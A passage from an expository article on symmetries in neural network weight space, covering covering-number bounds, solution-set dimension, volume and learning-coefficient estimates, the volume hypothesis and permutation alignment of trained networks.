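The covering number is hard to find directly for larger networks, so the usual method is to put a grid on the weights and use the function at each grid point as the centre of a ball. In the two-weight network, changing a and b by at most δ each changes their product by at most 20δ, so δ = 0.0005 is small enough. The grid needs 10,000 values for each weight, or 100 million pairs, so this method uses 20,000 times as many balls as necessary.

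Rescaling removes this excess. The earlier slice, where a = 10, contains every function, so the grid only needs to cover b, which takes exactly 5,000 values.

For a general network, let S be the number of weights and biases, H the number of hidden units that can be rescaled, and G the number of orderings of the hidden units. (S and G were D and N earlier.) A plain grid gives a bound proportional to ε^(−S). Shen (2023), in *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence*, used permutation symmetry to divide this bound by G. Deng and colleagues used rescaling as well, and proved that the covering number is at most

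(C/G) · ε^(−(S−H))

where C depends on the architecture and on the limits for the weights and inputs, but not on ε.

Like permutation symmetry, Shen's bound isn't limited to ReLU. The proof uses the slice where units are sorted by their biases. Since this slice has 1/G of the volume, Shen concludes that it needs about 1/G as many balls.

Dividing by the number of permutations is safe only when the grid is fine enough. Suppose 100 biases can each take ten values. Dividing the 10^100 combinations by 100! gives about 10^−58, but covering a nonempty set takes at least one ball. The true number of sorted combinations is about 4.3 trillion. Szymanski and colleagues dealt with the same problem in 2018 by counting orbits instead of dividing volumes, as do Deng and colleagues.

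### The proof in three steps

The upper bound of Deng and colleagues is easiest to follow for a fully connected network whose weights and biases all lie between −B and B.

1. **Fix the scale of each unit.** Starting with the first hidden layer, multiply each unit's incoming weights and bias by a common factor until the largest of them in absolute value equals B. The outgoing weights shrink by the same factor, so they stay within the limits. Then do the same for the next layer. If a unit has k incoming weights and biases, one of them is now B or −B and the other k − 1 can vary. Any of the k numbers may be the largest, with either sign, which gives 2k cases. (A unit whose incoming weights and bias are all zero stays as it is.)

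2. **Build the grid.** Let K be a number such that changing every weight by at most δ changes the output by at most Kδ. Then BK/ε evenly spaced values for each free weight are enough. Since all weights use the same values, reordering the units turns each grid point into another grid point.

3. **Count the orbits.** Reordered grid points compute the same function, so one ball per orbit is enough. Burnside's lemma gives the number of orbits as an average. For each of the G reorderings, count the grid points that it leaves unchanged, then add up these counts and divide by G.

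The earlier count of 330 orbits for a network with four hidden units, each with eight possible settings, follows from the lemma. Leaving every unit in place preserves all 8⁴ = 4,096 weight vectors. Swapping two units preserves a weight vector only if those units are identical, so each of the six swaps preserves 8³ = 512. Another 11 reorderings preserve 64 each, and the six that move all four units in a single cycle preserve eight each. The total is 4,096 + 3,072 + 704 + 48 = 7,920, and dividing by the 24 reorderings gives 330 orbits.

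More generally, q units with z settings each have z(z + 1)…(z + q − 1)/q! orbits. When z is much larger than q, as it is on a fine grid, this is almost exactly z^q/q!, so dividing z^q by the number of orderings is accurate.

### A worked count

For example, a network with 10 inputs, 100 hidden units and one output has 1,100 incoming weights and biases, 100 outgoing weights and one output bias, so S = 1,201. All 100 hidden units can be rescaled, so H = 100, and they can be permuted in G = 100! ways, or about 10^158. Let ε = 0.01.

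If we ignore constants, the plain grid gives 0.01^(−1,201), or 10^2402. Fixing the scales lowers the exponent from 1,201 to 1,101, which gives 10^2202. Dividing by 100! leaves 10^2044.

The constants are too large to ignore when computing the count itself. Suppose all weights, biases and inputs lie between −1 and 1. A hidden unit's output is then at most 11, and it changes by at most 11δ if every weight changes by at most δ. The network's output changes by at most 1,100δ from changes in the 100 outgoing weights, 1,100δ from changes in the hidden units' outputs, and δ from the change in the output bias. So K = 2,201, and each free weight needs 220,100 values.

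| Method | Ignoring constants | With the actual grid |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grid | 10^2402 | 10^6416 |
| Scales fixed | 10^2202 | 10^6016 |
| Scales fixed, reordered copies merged | 10^2044 | 10^5858 |

In the last column, fixing the scales removes 100 factors of 220,100 but adds 100 factors of 22, because any of a unit's 11 incoming weights and biases could be the largest. The figures in that column are upper limits, and the true covering number may be far lower, because K is calculated as if every weight change pushed the output in the same direction as strongly as possible.

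Ignoring constants, permutations reduce this network's count by a factor of about 10¹⁵⁸ whatever the value of ε, while rescaling reduces it by a factor of (1/ε)¹⁰⁰. Rescaling therefore gives the larger reduction when ε is below about 0.026.

### Where the bounds are sharp

Proving that the count is this large requires a lower bound. Finding many functions that are all more than 2ε apart from each other gives one, because no ball of radius ε can contain two of them.

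Ou and Bölcskei (2024), in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation*, derived upper and lower bounds on the logarithm of the covering number that match up to a constant factor. That factor multiplies the exponent of ε in the covering number, so bounds of this kind can't distinguish S from S − H.

Deng and colleagues proved that the exponent S − H is exact. They found a small cube of weight vectors in which S − H directions change the function independently, and a grid inside this cube gives enough well-separated functions to establish the exponent. The result covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks of any depth, as long as every hidden layer has at least two units or channels.

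For one hidden layer, they proved that dividing by G is also exact in the limit of small ε. Almost every function in the class comes from exactly G of the weight vectors with fixed scales, so the set of functions has 1/G of the volume it would have if all those weight vectors computed different functions. For deeper networks, their proof relies on the still unproven assumption that almost all weight vectors with maximal functional dimension have no equivalents outside their orbit. If up to three orbits could share a function, for example, the lower bound would be a third as large.

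The exponent describes the most varied part of the class, which may not be typical. In experiments, Grigsby and colleagues found that only 1% of random networks with five hidden layers of five units had full functional dimension. The covering number of that architecture still has exponent S − H, because a small region of weight space can produce that many functions.

The saving can be smaller for other activations. ReLU6, for example, cuts off a unit's output at 6, so doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing ones changes the function. For such activations, Deng and colleagues' upper bound has the full exponent S, still divided by G. Their lower bound has an exponent of about (S − H)/7, or (S − H)/4 if all the hidden widths are even, which leaves a wide gap between the two bounds.

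### How the saving depends on inputs and width

In a network with one hidden layer and d inputs, rescaling reduces the exponent by a fraction of about 1/(d + 2), because each hidden unit has d + 2 parameters (d incoming weights, a bias and an outgoing weight) but only one scale factor. The table shows networks with 100 hidden units at ε = 0.01, ignoring constants.

| Inputs | Plain grid | Scales fixed | Copies also merged | Total reduction in the power of ten |
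|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^602 | 10^402 | 10^244 | 59% |
| 10 | 10^2402 | 10^2202 | 10^2044 | 15% |
| 100 | 10^20,402 | 10^20,202 | 10^20,044 | 1.8% |
| 784 | 10^157,202 | 10^157,002 | 10^156,844 | 0.23% |

Widening the hidden layer barely changes the share of the count's base-10 exponent that rescaling removes, but it increases the share that permutations remove. With ten inputs, the permutation share rises from 6.6% at 100 units to 10.7% at 1,000. This growth is limited because K increases in proportion to the width, so a wider network needs a finer grid. Once the plain grid has at least as many values per weight as there are hidden units, permutations can't remove more than a twelfth of the exponent.

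In deep networks, both savings become small as the layers widen, because the number of weights grows with the square of the width. For the clothing network, the two symmetries together reduce a plain count of 10^1,339,412 to about 10^1,335,031, or by 0.33% of the power of ten. (The distance here is the largest difference in any of its ten outputs.)

Depth also affects how many functions a network can compute when the number of parameters is fixed. Szymanski and colleagues compared their network with four hidden units in one layer to one with two layers of two units. Both have 12 parameters, but the deeper one has only four orderings of its hidden units instead of 24. With two possible values per parameter and ReLU units, the deeper network could compute 147 distinguishable functions, compared with 41 for the shallower one.

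### The target needs its own count

Statisticians mainly use covering numbers to bound a model's error on new data. Deng and colleagues show that for least-squares regression with n examples, the error from estimating the function is at most of order (S − H)·log(n)/n. They also show that, in the worst case, no method can do better than order (S − H)/n as n grows. For a network with far more weights than examples, this kind of upper bound can exceed any error the network could make. Shen acknowledges this problem for the bound that uses permutations alone.

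These limits are loose partly because they allow for every function the architecture can compute, while training is meant to find functions with low loss. Finding the target's share requires counting the low-loss functions separately, which neither Shen nor Deng and colleagues do.

As with volume, merging the copies need not change the target's share. Suppose the network with 10 inputs and 100 hidden units has to fit 50 training examples to within ε = 0.01, and each example removes one dimension from the set of acceptable functions. Ignoring constants, the counts are:

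| Method | All functions | Functions that fit | Share that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grid | 10^2402 | 10^2302 | 10^−100 |
| Scales fixed, copies merged | 10^2044 | 10^1944 | 10^−100 |

When the target consists of simple functions, its share of the functions can differ greatly from its share of weight space. Suppose the target is the set of functions that need at most 50 of the 100 hidden units. A network with 50 units has S − H = 551 and 50! orderings of those units, so it can compute about 10^1038 functions, which is less than one in 10^1000 of the functions that the larger network can compute.

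The same functions are much more common in weight space. If all inputs lie between 0 and 1, a hidden unit is inactive whenever its ten incoming weights and its bias are all negative. When starting weights and biases are drawn symmetrically around zero, the probability of this is 1 in 2,048 for each unit. The probability that at least 50 of the 100 units are inactive is therefore about 3 in 10^137. This is more than 10^860 times larger than these functions' share of all functions, because random initialisation is more likely to produce functions that leave many weights free to vary.

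If all weights lie between −B and B, the slice of sorted networks has volume (2B)^S/G, which goes to zero as one hidden layer widens. Shen suggests that this may explain why large networks are easier to train. But this argument has the earlier problem of dividing only the volume of the weight space by G, when sorting the units also divides the volume of the solutions by G. The slice can also grow if neighbouring layers widen together. For the clothing network with B = 1, the slice has a volume of about 2^661,956.

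Shen also proves that if training always succeeds from a neighbourhood of one solution, the chance of starting near that solution or one of its copies is up to G times the chance of starting near that solution alone. This use of G is correct because the neighbourhoods don't overlap. However, the chance of starting in a single neighbourhood falls as the network grows. In the clothing network, even a neighbourhood covering 99% of each weight's starting range would lose 0.0145 bits per parameter, more than the 0.0116 bits that the copies add.

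A count of low-loss functions would also need a suitable distance between functions. The bounds of Shen and of Deng and colleagues compare functions on all allowed inputs, so two networks that agree on every training example can still count as different. Both papers suggest future work on equivalence over a finite set of observed inputs. A count based on that equivalence would come closer to measuring the low-loss set.

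## Estimating how much size is left

A low-loss set contains many copies of each solution and also solutions that compute different functions. One can compare how much each contributes to the set's size by dimension or by volume. Dimension is easier because, for networks that fit their training data exactly, it takes only a subtraction.

### Counting dimensions

To fit a training example exactly, the weights and biases must satisfy one equation for each output, and each equation normally removes one dimension from the set of solutions. In *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, Cooper (2018) proved that for networks with smooth activation functions, the dimension of a nonempty solution set is the number of weights and biases minus the number of equations. The set is also smooth, though this may require an arbitrarily small change to the labels.

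The proof maps each weight vector to its list of errors on the training data. Solutions are the weight vectors whose errors are all zero. If small weight changes can adjust all the errors independently at every solution, the implicit function theorem implies that the solution set is smooth and has the expected dimension. By Sard's theorem, this condition holds for almost all choices of labels, so if it fails, a tiny random change to the labels restores it.

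The network f(x) = abx shows both cases. If the only training example is x = 1 with label 1, the solutions form the curve ab = 1. This curve has dimension 2 − 1 = 1, and that one dimension comes entirely from rescaling. If the label is 0, the solutions are the two lines a = 0 and b = 0, which cross at the origin, so the set isn't smooth there. Changing the label to 0.001 replaces the two lines with a smooth hyperbola.

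The clothing network has 669,706 weights and biases. Its 60,000 training images with ten outputs each give 600,000 equations, which leaves a solution set with 69,706 dimensions. Rescaling accounts for 1,024 of them, or 1.5%, and permutations account for none. Moving along the other 68,682 dimensions keeps the outputs the same on the training images but generally changes them on other images.

The share that comes from rescaling depends on the amount of data:

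| Training images | Equations | Dimensions left | Share from rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 659,706 | 0.16% |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 569,706 | 0.18% |
| 60,000 | 600,000 | 69,706 | 1.5% |
| 66,000 | 660,000 | 9,706 | 10.6% |
| 66,868 | 668,680 | 1,026 | 99.8% |

Rescaling can affect whether an exact fit is possible. With 473 units per hidden layer instead of 512, the network would have 600,247 weights and biases, slightly more than the 600,000 equations. But 946 dimensions of this parameter space are rescalings, which don't change any output, so only 599,301 are available to satisfy the equations. Almost all choices of labels would therefore have no solution.

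### Where the dimension count fails

Cooper's theorem requires a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. Smoothing the corner of the ReLU would meet this requirement but destroy the exact rescaling symmetry, so strictly speaking the figures of 69,706 and 1,024 apply to different networks. We can adapt the argument to ReLU by fixing which units are active on which training images, which makes the outputs polynomials in the weights. There are finitely many patterns of active units, and Sard's theorem applies to each.

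It is harder to show that the solution set isn't empty. Cooper's guarantee applies only if the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are training examples, and the clothing network has 512 units for 60,000 images. A follow-up, *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020), says solutions should exist at much smaller widths, but doesn't prove it. It describes this intermediate range as the hardest to analyse and the one where real networks usually lie.

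The theorem covers squared error and similar losses, which are zero when the outputs match the labels. Cross-entropy with ordinary class labels never reaches zero at finite weights, so it has no exact solutions. For any continuous loss, if solutions include all weight vectors with loss below some threshold above the minimum, the solution set regains full dimension, because each solution has a small ball of other solutions around it.

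Volume is therefore the more useful measure for most trained networks, and Cooper's result also helps estimate it. At a solution where the errors can vary independently, the loss curves upwards in exactly as many directions as there are equations. The volume exponent λ is half that number, or 300,000 for the clothing network, which is below the earlier upper limit of 334,341.

### Measuring the region around one network

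Scherlis and Belrose measure a star domain around the trained weight vector (the anchor). This region contains every point that a straight line from the anchor can reach before the network's behaviour changes too much. The change in behaviour is the KL divergence between the anchor's output probabilities and those of the changed network, averaged over a set of inputs. The usual limit is 0.01 nats.

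One could use the training loss instead, but the KL divergence needs no labels and is always zero at the anchor. It also gives a more compact region, because two networks can have the same loss but different outputs.

To find the volume, Scherlis and Belrose pick a random direction u and use binary search to find the distance r(u) from the anchor to the boundary. In D dimensions,

volume = (S/D) × average of r(u)^D

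where S is the surface area of a sphere of radius 1. In two dimensions S is 2π, so a disc of radius r has the familiar area πr².

This volume can be infinite, as it was for the digit-reading network with unused pixels. The method therefore measures the region's probability under a Gaussian starting distribution. Along each direction, it integrates the Gaussian density times r^(D−1) from the anchor to the boundary. If a weight has no effect, the line along it never reaches a boundary, but the density falls fast enough to keep the integral finite.

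Straight lines miss most rescaled copies because rescaling orbits are curved. In the two-weight network, the low-loss band |ab − 1| ≤ 0.01 has an area of 0.092 inside the 10 × 10 square. Lines from (1, 1) that stay in the band reach an area of only about 0.008, or 8% of the band. This undercount matters little for a whole network. Even if each of the clothing network's 1,024 scale factors reduced the volume by a factor of 12, the total reduction would be a factor of about 10^1105, less than the 10^2333 from permutations.

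### Why the estimate comes out too low

Averaging over all directions gives the exact volume, but averaging over a sample of them almost never does. For example, an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions with 500 half-axes of length 1 and 500 of length 10 has the same volume as a ball of radius √10, or about 3.16. A random direction has about equal components along the short and long axes, and the short axes limit the distance from the center to the boundary to about 1.41. A typical direction therefore gives an estimate (3.16/1.41)^1000, or about 10^352, times too small.

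The difference comes from rare directions that lie almost entirely along the long axes, and a sample of a few thousand directions will almost never include one. For real networks, Scherlis and Belrose expect the basic estimate to be millions of orders of magnitude too low.

A large overestimate is very unlikely. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the estimate is too high by a factor of at least 10^m is at most 1 in 10^m. One can therefore treat the result as a lower bound on the volume, and if two versions of the method disagree, the larger answer is almost certainly more accurate.

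This gives a simple way to test improvements. The main improvement is *preconditioning*, which stretches the random directions along axes where the region is probably long and then corrects for the stretching. In the ellipsoid, stretching the directions tenfold along the long axes would give the exact volume from a single direction.

For a trained network, the curvature of the KL divergence indicates the directions in which the region is long. On the digit network, using only the diagonal of the curvature matrix raised the estimate substantially. Statistics that the Adam optimiser collects during training worked about as well. The full curvature matrix hardly helped, which surprised Scherlis and Belrose. They suspect that the directions with the least curvature at the anchor differ slightly from those in which the region extends farthest.

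### Results for three networks

They tested the method on networks of very different sizes:

| Network | Weights and biases | Inputs used to compare behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Digit reader | 4,810 | 773 images |
| ConvNeXt, an image classifier | 3.4 million | 1,024 photographs |
| Pythia 31M, a language model | About 30.5 million | 10,926 tokens of text |

The local volume of Pythia fell throughout training, quickly at first and then more steadily. This is expected if a network that has learned more takes more information to specify.

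The ConvNeXt experiment compared a normal network with a "poisoned" one, whose training loss had an extra term that encouraged wrong answers on a separate "poison" set of photographs. The poisoned network still did well on the ordinary training data, but did worse than the normal one on new photographs. By the end of training it also had the smaller estimated volume, with or without preconditioning. Its estimated volume had been the larger of the two until about 30,000 steps, which is also when the loss on ordinary new photographs and the loss on the poison set diverged strongly.

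The result held when Scherlis and Belrose compared behaviour only on the ordinary training photographs, where the two networks were almost indistinguishable. Symmetry can't explain the difference, because both networks have the same architecture and so the same permutations. But both estimates are lower bounds, and the method could underestimate one region more than the other. The match in timing makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

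### How much the permuted copies add for Pythia

The total for all permuted copies of Pythia 31M is Scherlis and Belrose's estimate for a single network multiplied by the number of copies.

Pythia 31M has six layers, each with 1,024 hidden units and eight attention heads, the parts that combine information from different positions in the text. The layers pass along a vector with 256 channels for each position. All of these can be reordered:

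| What is reordered | Number of orderings |
|---|---|
| Hidden units in all six layers | 10^15,838 |
| Attention heads in all six layers | 10^28 |
| Channels of the shared vector | 10^507 |
| All together | 10^16,373 |

Reordering the channels inside each attention head would add at most a few thousand to the exponent.

Multiplying by 10^16,373 changes the probability from 1 in 10^360,000,000 to about 1 in 10^359,984,000, which lowers the exponent by 0.005%. The copies contribute 0.0018 bits per parameter, compared with 39 for the whole estimate. The correction is also much smaller than the possible rounding error, since an exponent quoted as 3.6 × 10^8 could be off by five million.

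Pythia's hidden units use a smooth activation function, GELU, so they have no rescaling symmetry. But its attention heads have a continuous symmetry, because multiplying a head's value matrix by any invertible 32 × 32 matrix can be undone by multiplying its output matrix by the inverse. Across 48 heads, this gives 49,152 dimensions, or 0.16% of the network's total.

### Weights that the estimate should not count

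When Scherlis and Belrose varied the limit on the KL divergence, Pythia's estimated volume was roughly proportional to the limit raised to the power D/2. At this rate, doubling the limit from 0.01 to 0.02 nats raises the estimate by a factor of about 10^4,600,000, far more than counting all the permuted copies does.

The true power must be less than D/2, because a power of D/2 would mean that the behaviour constrains every weight. Pythia has a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens and stores 256 input weights for each. The test text has only 10,926 tokens, so at least 39,378 vocabulary entries never appear in it. Their input weights, about 10.1 million in total, have no effect on the measured behaviour. The true power is therefore at most 10.2 million, compared with 15.2 million for D/2.

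ConvNeXt gives an even clearer case. Each photograph has ten output probabilities that sum to 1, so 1,024 photographs provide 9,216 independent numbers. Near the anchor, at most 9,216 of the 3.4 million directions can change these numbers to first order. Yet the estimated power was again about D/2 over most of the range.

Straight-line sampling is probably the reason. A random direction changes every weight, including some that matter, so the distance to the boundary shrinks in proportion to the square root of the limit. Raising that distance to the power D makes the estimated volume scale as the limit to the power D/2, however many weights are free. Scherlis and Belrose instead suggest that the KL divergence or the Gaussian distribution is responsible. Neither can fully explain it, because the weights for unused vocabulary are free under both.

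If the estimate of 360 million orders of magnitude is spread evenly over Pythia's weights, the unused vocabulary accounts for about 120 million of them, over 7,000 times the exponent from the permuted copies. Preconditioning may already have recovered part of that 120 million, so the true error could be smaller.

The permuted copies also limit how large the volume can be. They all have the same probability under the starting distribution, and if their regions don't overlap, their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. The region around one copy therefore has a probability of at most 1 in 10^16,373. The true exponent for Pythia is between about 16,000 and 360 million. The copies would account for a tenth of the exponent only if it were about 160,000, roughly 2,200 times smaller than the estimate of 360 million.

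### What the learning coefficient adds

One can estimate the volume exponent λ, or learning coefficient, instead of the volume itself. Lau and colleagues add random noise to the weights while gradient steps pull them back towards low loss and a further force keeps them near the trained network. They estimate λ by multiplying the average rise in loss by nβ, a constant that sets how strongly the sampling favours low loss.

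To see why this works, take a model with one weight, w, and loss w². The sampling density is proportional to exp(−nβw²), so the average loss is 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. A loss of w⁴ gives 1/4, and a weight with no effect gives zero. The method therefore counts each direction according to how steeply the loss rises along it.

The estimates were accurate for deep linear networks (networks with no activation function) with up to 100 million parameters, where the theoretical value is known. Lau and colleagues had no true value for ResNet-18, so they could compare only relative values. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower estimates and better accuracy on new images.

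Permuting a network doesn't affect its exponent, and in theory neither does rescaling. The sampler could still make the estimate depend on scale, because its noise may affect large and small weights differently. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* tested this by rescaling two adjacent layers of a small ReLU network over eight orders of magnitude. With suitable preconditioning, the estimate stayed the same up to statistical error.

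### Loss and behaviour give different exponents

The exponent depends on whether a nearby network must match only the trained network's loss or also its outputs. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) defines a *behavioural loss*, which measures how far a network's outputs are from those of the original network. Matching all the outputs on the training data is stricter than matching the average loss, so the behavioural exponent is at least as high as the one for the training loss.

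The exponent λ also depends on which inputs are used to compare outputs. If the clothing network fits its training images exactly, matching its outputs on those images gives λ = 300,000. Matching its outputs on every possible image can raise λ to 334,341, half the dimension of the quotient, because the function can change in 68,682 dimensions without affecting its outputs on the training images. Rescaling adds nothing to either value of λ.

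For language models, the estimates differ far more than this. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) estimates λ in the hundreds for Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Scherlis and Belrose's slope for Pythia 31M corresponds to a λ of 15.2 million. If λ were 300, halving the tolerance would shrink the solution set by 300 bits instead of 15 million, and the 54,000 bits from Pythia's permuted copies would no longer be small by comparison.

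Urdshals and colleagues describe their estimates of λ as unrealistic for networks of this size, but find them useful for comparing checkpoints of the same model. To test this, they rounded the weights to fewer and fewer levels until the loss rose by 0.5. Over much of training, the number of levels needed rose almost linearly with the estimated λ (R² of at least 0.98). Both quantities also rise with training time, which makes a close fit easier to get.

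*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives a reason to distrust the absolute values of these estimates. In Pythia-1B, the usual sampling settings moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the region around the trained network. Holding the weights close enough to prevent this made the estimate depend mainly on the restraining force.

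They instead measured curvature directly, for all 144 attention heads and feedforward blocks at 154 points in training, and counted a direction as constrained if its curvature exceeded a cutoff. The count kept rising as the cutoff fell, whereas it would have leveled off if there were a clear gap between constrained and free directions. Over the lowest part of the range, reducing the cutoff tenfold roughly quadrupled the count. The exponent for a network like this therefore depends on the tolerance, so a single value of λ can't be used to extrapolate its volume from one tolerance to another.

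### Whether training favours larger volumes

Scherlis and Belrose distinguish several versions of the volume hypothesis, the idea that networks generalise well mainly because good solutions take up more of weight space. In the strongest version, training samples networks from the Bayesian posterior, so the chance of ending at a given weight vector depends only on the starting distribution and the loss. They think this is probably false. In a bowl-shaped minimum, for example, gradient descent converges exponentially faster in steep directions than in flat ones, so the networks it produces don't follow the posterior distribution.

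A weaker version compares whole regions. Let A and B be two regions with low training loss, μ the starting distribution, and d(A) the average factor by which training has raised the probability density in A. Then

P(A)/P(B) = μ(A)/μ(B) × d(A)/d(B)

where P is the probability that training ends in a region. The hypothesis is that the volume ratio matters more than the density ratio. If A is a million times larger than B, but training favours points in B by a factor of 100, training still ends in A 10,000 times as often. Merging symmetric copies changes none of these ratios, provided that A and B consist of whole orbits.

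The poisoned ConvNeXt agrees with the hypothesis, since the network that generalised worse had the smaller estimated volume. A stronger test compares trained networks with random solutions to the same task. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) made this comparison for networks whose weights can only be −1 or +1, to explain two conflicting results. Peleg and Hein (2024) found that random networks fitting up to 32 examples did worse than trained ones. Yang and colleagues used more data and found that typical low-loss networks often did as well as trained ones, or better.

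Their smallest network has 75,958 weights, so checking all 2^75,958 settings is impossible. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and favours accuracy levels it has visited less often. From how much favouring it took to visit every level equally often, they estimated how many weight vectors have each accuracy. The longest run took 645 hours.

Nearly all the networks that fit every training example had about the same accuracy on new images, so a random solution would almost certainly have close to the most common accuracy. For the smallest network, the table compares this value with the accuracy from ordinary gradient descent.

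| Training examples | Digits, random | Digits, trained | Clothing, random | Clothing, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The advantage of training fell from 30 to 13.5 percentage points on digits and from 27 to 9 on clothing. Most of the other networks showed the same trend, although for a deeper network on digits the gap grew from 8 to 13 points between 300 and 600 examples. With little data, the volume of good solutions explains only part of training's success. It explains more as the data increase, but a gap remained at 600 examples, and nobody knows whether it would close with the much larger datasets used to train ordinary networks.

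Pakman and colleagues also object to treating the hypothesis as a basic explanation. Whether a solution generalises well depends on data outside the training set, so volume alone can't define a good solution. They prefer to start from simplicity bias, the tendency of random weights to produce simple functions, and to treat the large volume of good solutions as a consequence of that bias.

Two other papers from 2026 measure volume differently. One of them, *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks*, estimates what fraction of the space at a fixed distance from a trained network consists of good solutions. For ReLU networks, such a measure depends on the scale of each unit unless one fixes the scales beforehand.

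*The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) calculates how adding one hidden unit changes the chance of starting near a solution. It treats the original network's low-loss region as an ellipsoid and assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction. With ReLU units, this assumption would fail because rescaling leaves one flat direction per hidden unit, and the formula for the ellipsoid's volume would then give infinity.

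## Checking whether two trained networks are copies of each other

Training the same architecture twice from different starting weights gives two weight vectors that look unrelated. The second network could be a copy of the first with its neurons reordered and its weights rescaled, or a different solution.

If two networks give clearly different outputs on even one input, they are not exact copies. Laurent and colleagues used this test on their ResNet-18s and found no pair close to being copies. It is harder to tell how far apart two solutions are in the quotient space and whether the loss stays low all the way between them. This requires first finding the copy of one network that best matches the other, which is called *alignment*.

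### The procedure

For two ReLU networks A and B with the same architecture:

1. Normalise both networks, so that every hidden unit's incoming weights have length 1.
2. Match the hidden units. In each layer, give every pairing of a unit in A with a unit in B a similarity score, such as the dot product of their incoming weights. Then find the one-to-one matching with the highest total score.
3. Apply the resulting permutation to B.
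4. Measure the distance between A and the reordered B.
5. Compute the loss at points along the straight line between them.
6. Compare the two networks' outputs on new inputs, for example by counting how often they predict different classes.

Step 5 gives the *barrier*, the most by which the loss on the line exceeds a straight-line blend of the losses at its two ends. If the aligned weight vectors are w_A and w_B, the barrier is the largest value, for t between 0 and 1, of

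L((1 − t)·w_A + t·w_B) − [(1 − t)·L(w_A) + t·L(w_B)]

Two networks with a barrier of about zero are *linearly mode connected*. If both are in the low-loss set, so is every point on the line between them. Some researchers measure the barrier using the error rate instead of the loss.

Step 6 gives the same result with or without alignment, because the first three steps don't change any outputs.

The procedure also needs a control, which is to shuffle A's units at random and check that the matching recovers the original order. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) ran this check a handful of times in *Git Re-Basin*, and their algorithm found the exact permutation after three or four passes over the layers.

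### A small matching example

Let A be the earlier two-unit network, with units (2, −1, 3) and (−1, 4, −2) and output bias 1. Let B have units (−2, 8, −1) and (1, −0.5, 6) and the same output bias. B is a copy of A with its units swapped and rescaled.

After normalising, the incoming weight and bias of A's first unit are (0.89, −0.45), and those of its second are (−0.24, 0.97). B has the same two pairs in the opposite order. Keeping B's order gives a total similarity of −1.30, and swapping its units gives 2, the highest possible. The table shows what happens at the midpoint between the networks, where the correct outputs are −7, −2, 14 and 28.

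| Steps applied | Distance from A to B | f(0) | f(1) | f(3) | f(5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Units matched | 5.3 | −8 | −2.4 | 15.6 | 31.4 |
| Normalised and matched | 0 | −7 | −2 | 14 | 28 |

If we average the weights of the two networks without aligning them first, the incoming weights cancel and the averaged network's output doesn't depend on its input, even though the two originals compute the same function. Matching the units without rescaling them removes most of the error, but the different scales still distort the result.

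### Why matching can miss the best permutation

Real networks rarely match perfectly, so the pairing method matters. Suppose A's first unit has similarity 0.9 to B's first unit and 0.8 to B's second, while A's second unit has similarity 0.8 to B's first and 0.1 to B's second. Pairing the two most similar units first gives a total of 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0, but the other pairing gives 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. Standard assignment algorithms quickly find the pairing with the highest total similarity for one layer.

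In a network with several hidden layers, the best order for the neurons in one layer depends on the order of those in the next. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that finding the permutation that brings two networks closest together is NP-hard for networks with two or more hidden layers, so no fast algorithm is likely to solve every case.

They also give an example in which matching one layer at a time fails. Two networks with two hidden layers and no activation function both compute roughly f(x) = x. In A, the signal passes through the first unit of each hidden layer, and in B through the second. The weights from the input are 1 and 1.01 in both networks, so matching from the first layer onwards leaves B's units in their original order. Averaging the weights of A and B then gives a network that computes about 0.5x. If the units in both hidden layers of B are swapped first, the averaged network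 computes 1.005x.

The *weight matching* algorithm updates the permutation of one layer at a time, using the weights on both sides of that layer, and repeats until no permutation changes. On ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on the large photograph dataset ImageNet, the midpoint network had an accuracy of 51%. Limiting the algorithm to a single pass reduced accuracy to about 7%.

Even the best permutation can fail to reveal that two networks compute the same function. Ainsworth and colleagues built two small classifiers, each with two inputs between −1 and 1 and two hidden layers of two units. One tests the first input in its first layer and the second input in its second layer, while the other does the reverse. None of the four reorderings removes the barrier between them. Yet working through their weights shows that both compute −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₂) for all allowed inputs, so comparing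 their outputs identifies them as equivalent.

### Flat and sharp solutions after alignment

In *Deep Networks on Toroids* (2022), Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues used normalisation and alignment to study how solutions are arranged. They normalised each hidden unit's incoming weights to lie on a sphere of radius 1. They also fixed the length of the last layer as a whole, since multiplying all the outputs by one positive number doesn't change which class scores highest. Each network is then a point on a product of spheres. The product of two circles is the surface of a doughnut, or torus, which explains the title.

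Pittorino and colleagues follow the shortest arc between two points on a sphere, because a straight line would pass through the sphere's interior. The arc between two unit vectors at an angle φ has length φ, and the squared distance between two networks is the sum of the squared arc lengths over all the spheres. They call this space function space, but it is closer to the quotient space, because it still contains separate points that represent the same function for reasons other than permutation and rescaling.

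One study compared solutions from three training methods: ordinary gradient descent, a variant designed to find flat minima, and a method that starts from deliberately bad weights and finds sharp minima. It measured flatness by multiplying every weight by a random factor near 1 and recording how much the training error rose. Because this noise is proportional to the weights, rescaled copies of a network are equally flat by this measure, whereas their ordinary curvature can differ.

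One of their three architectures had two hidden layers of 512 units, like the clothing network, and was trained on datasets that included clothing images. The other two were a small convolutional network and VGG16, which is much deeper.

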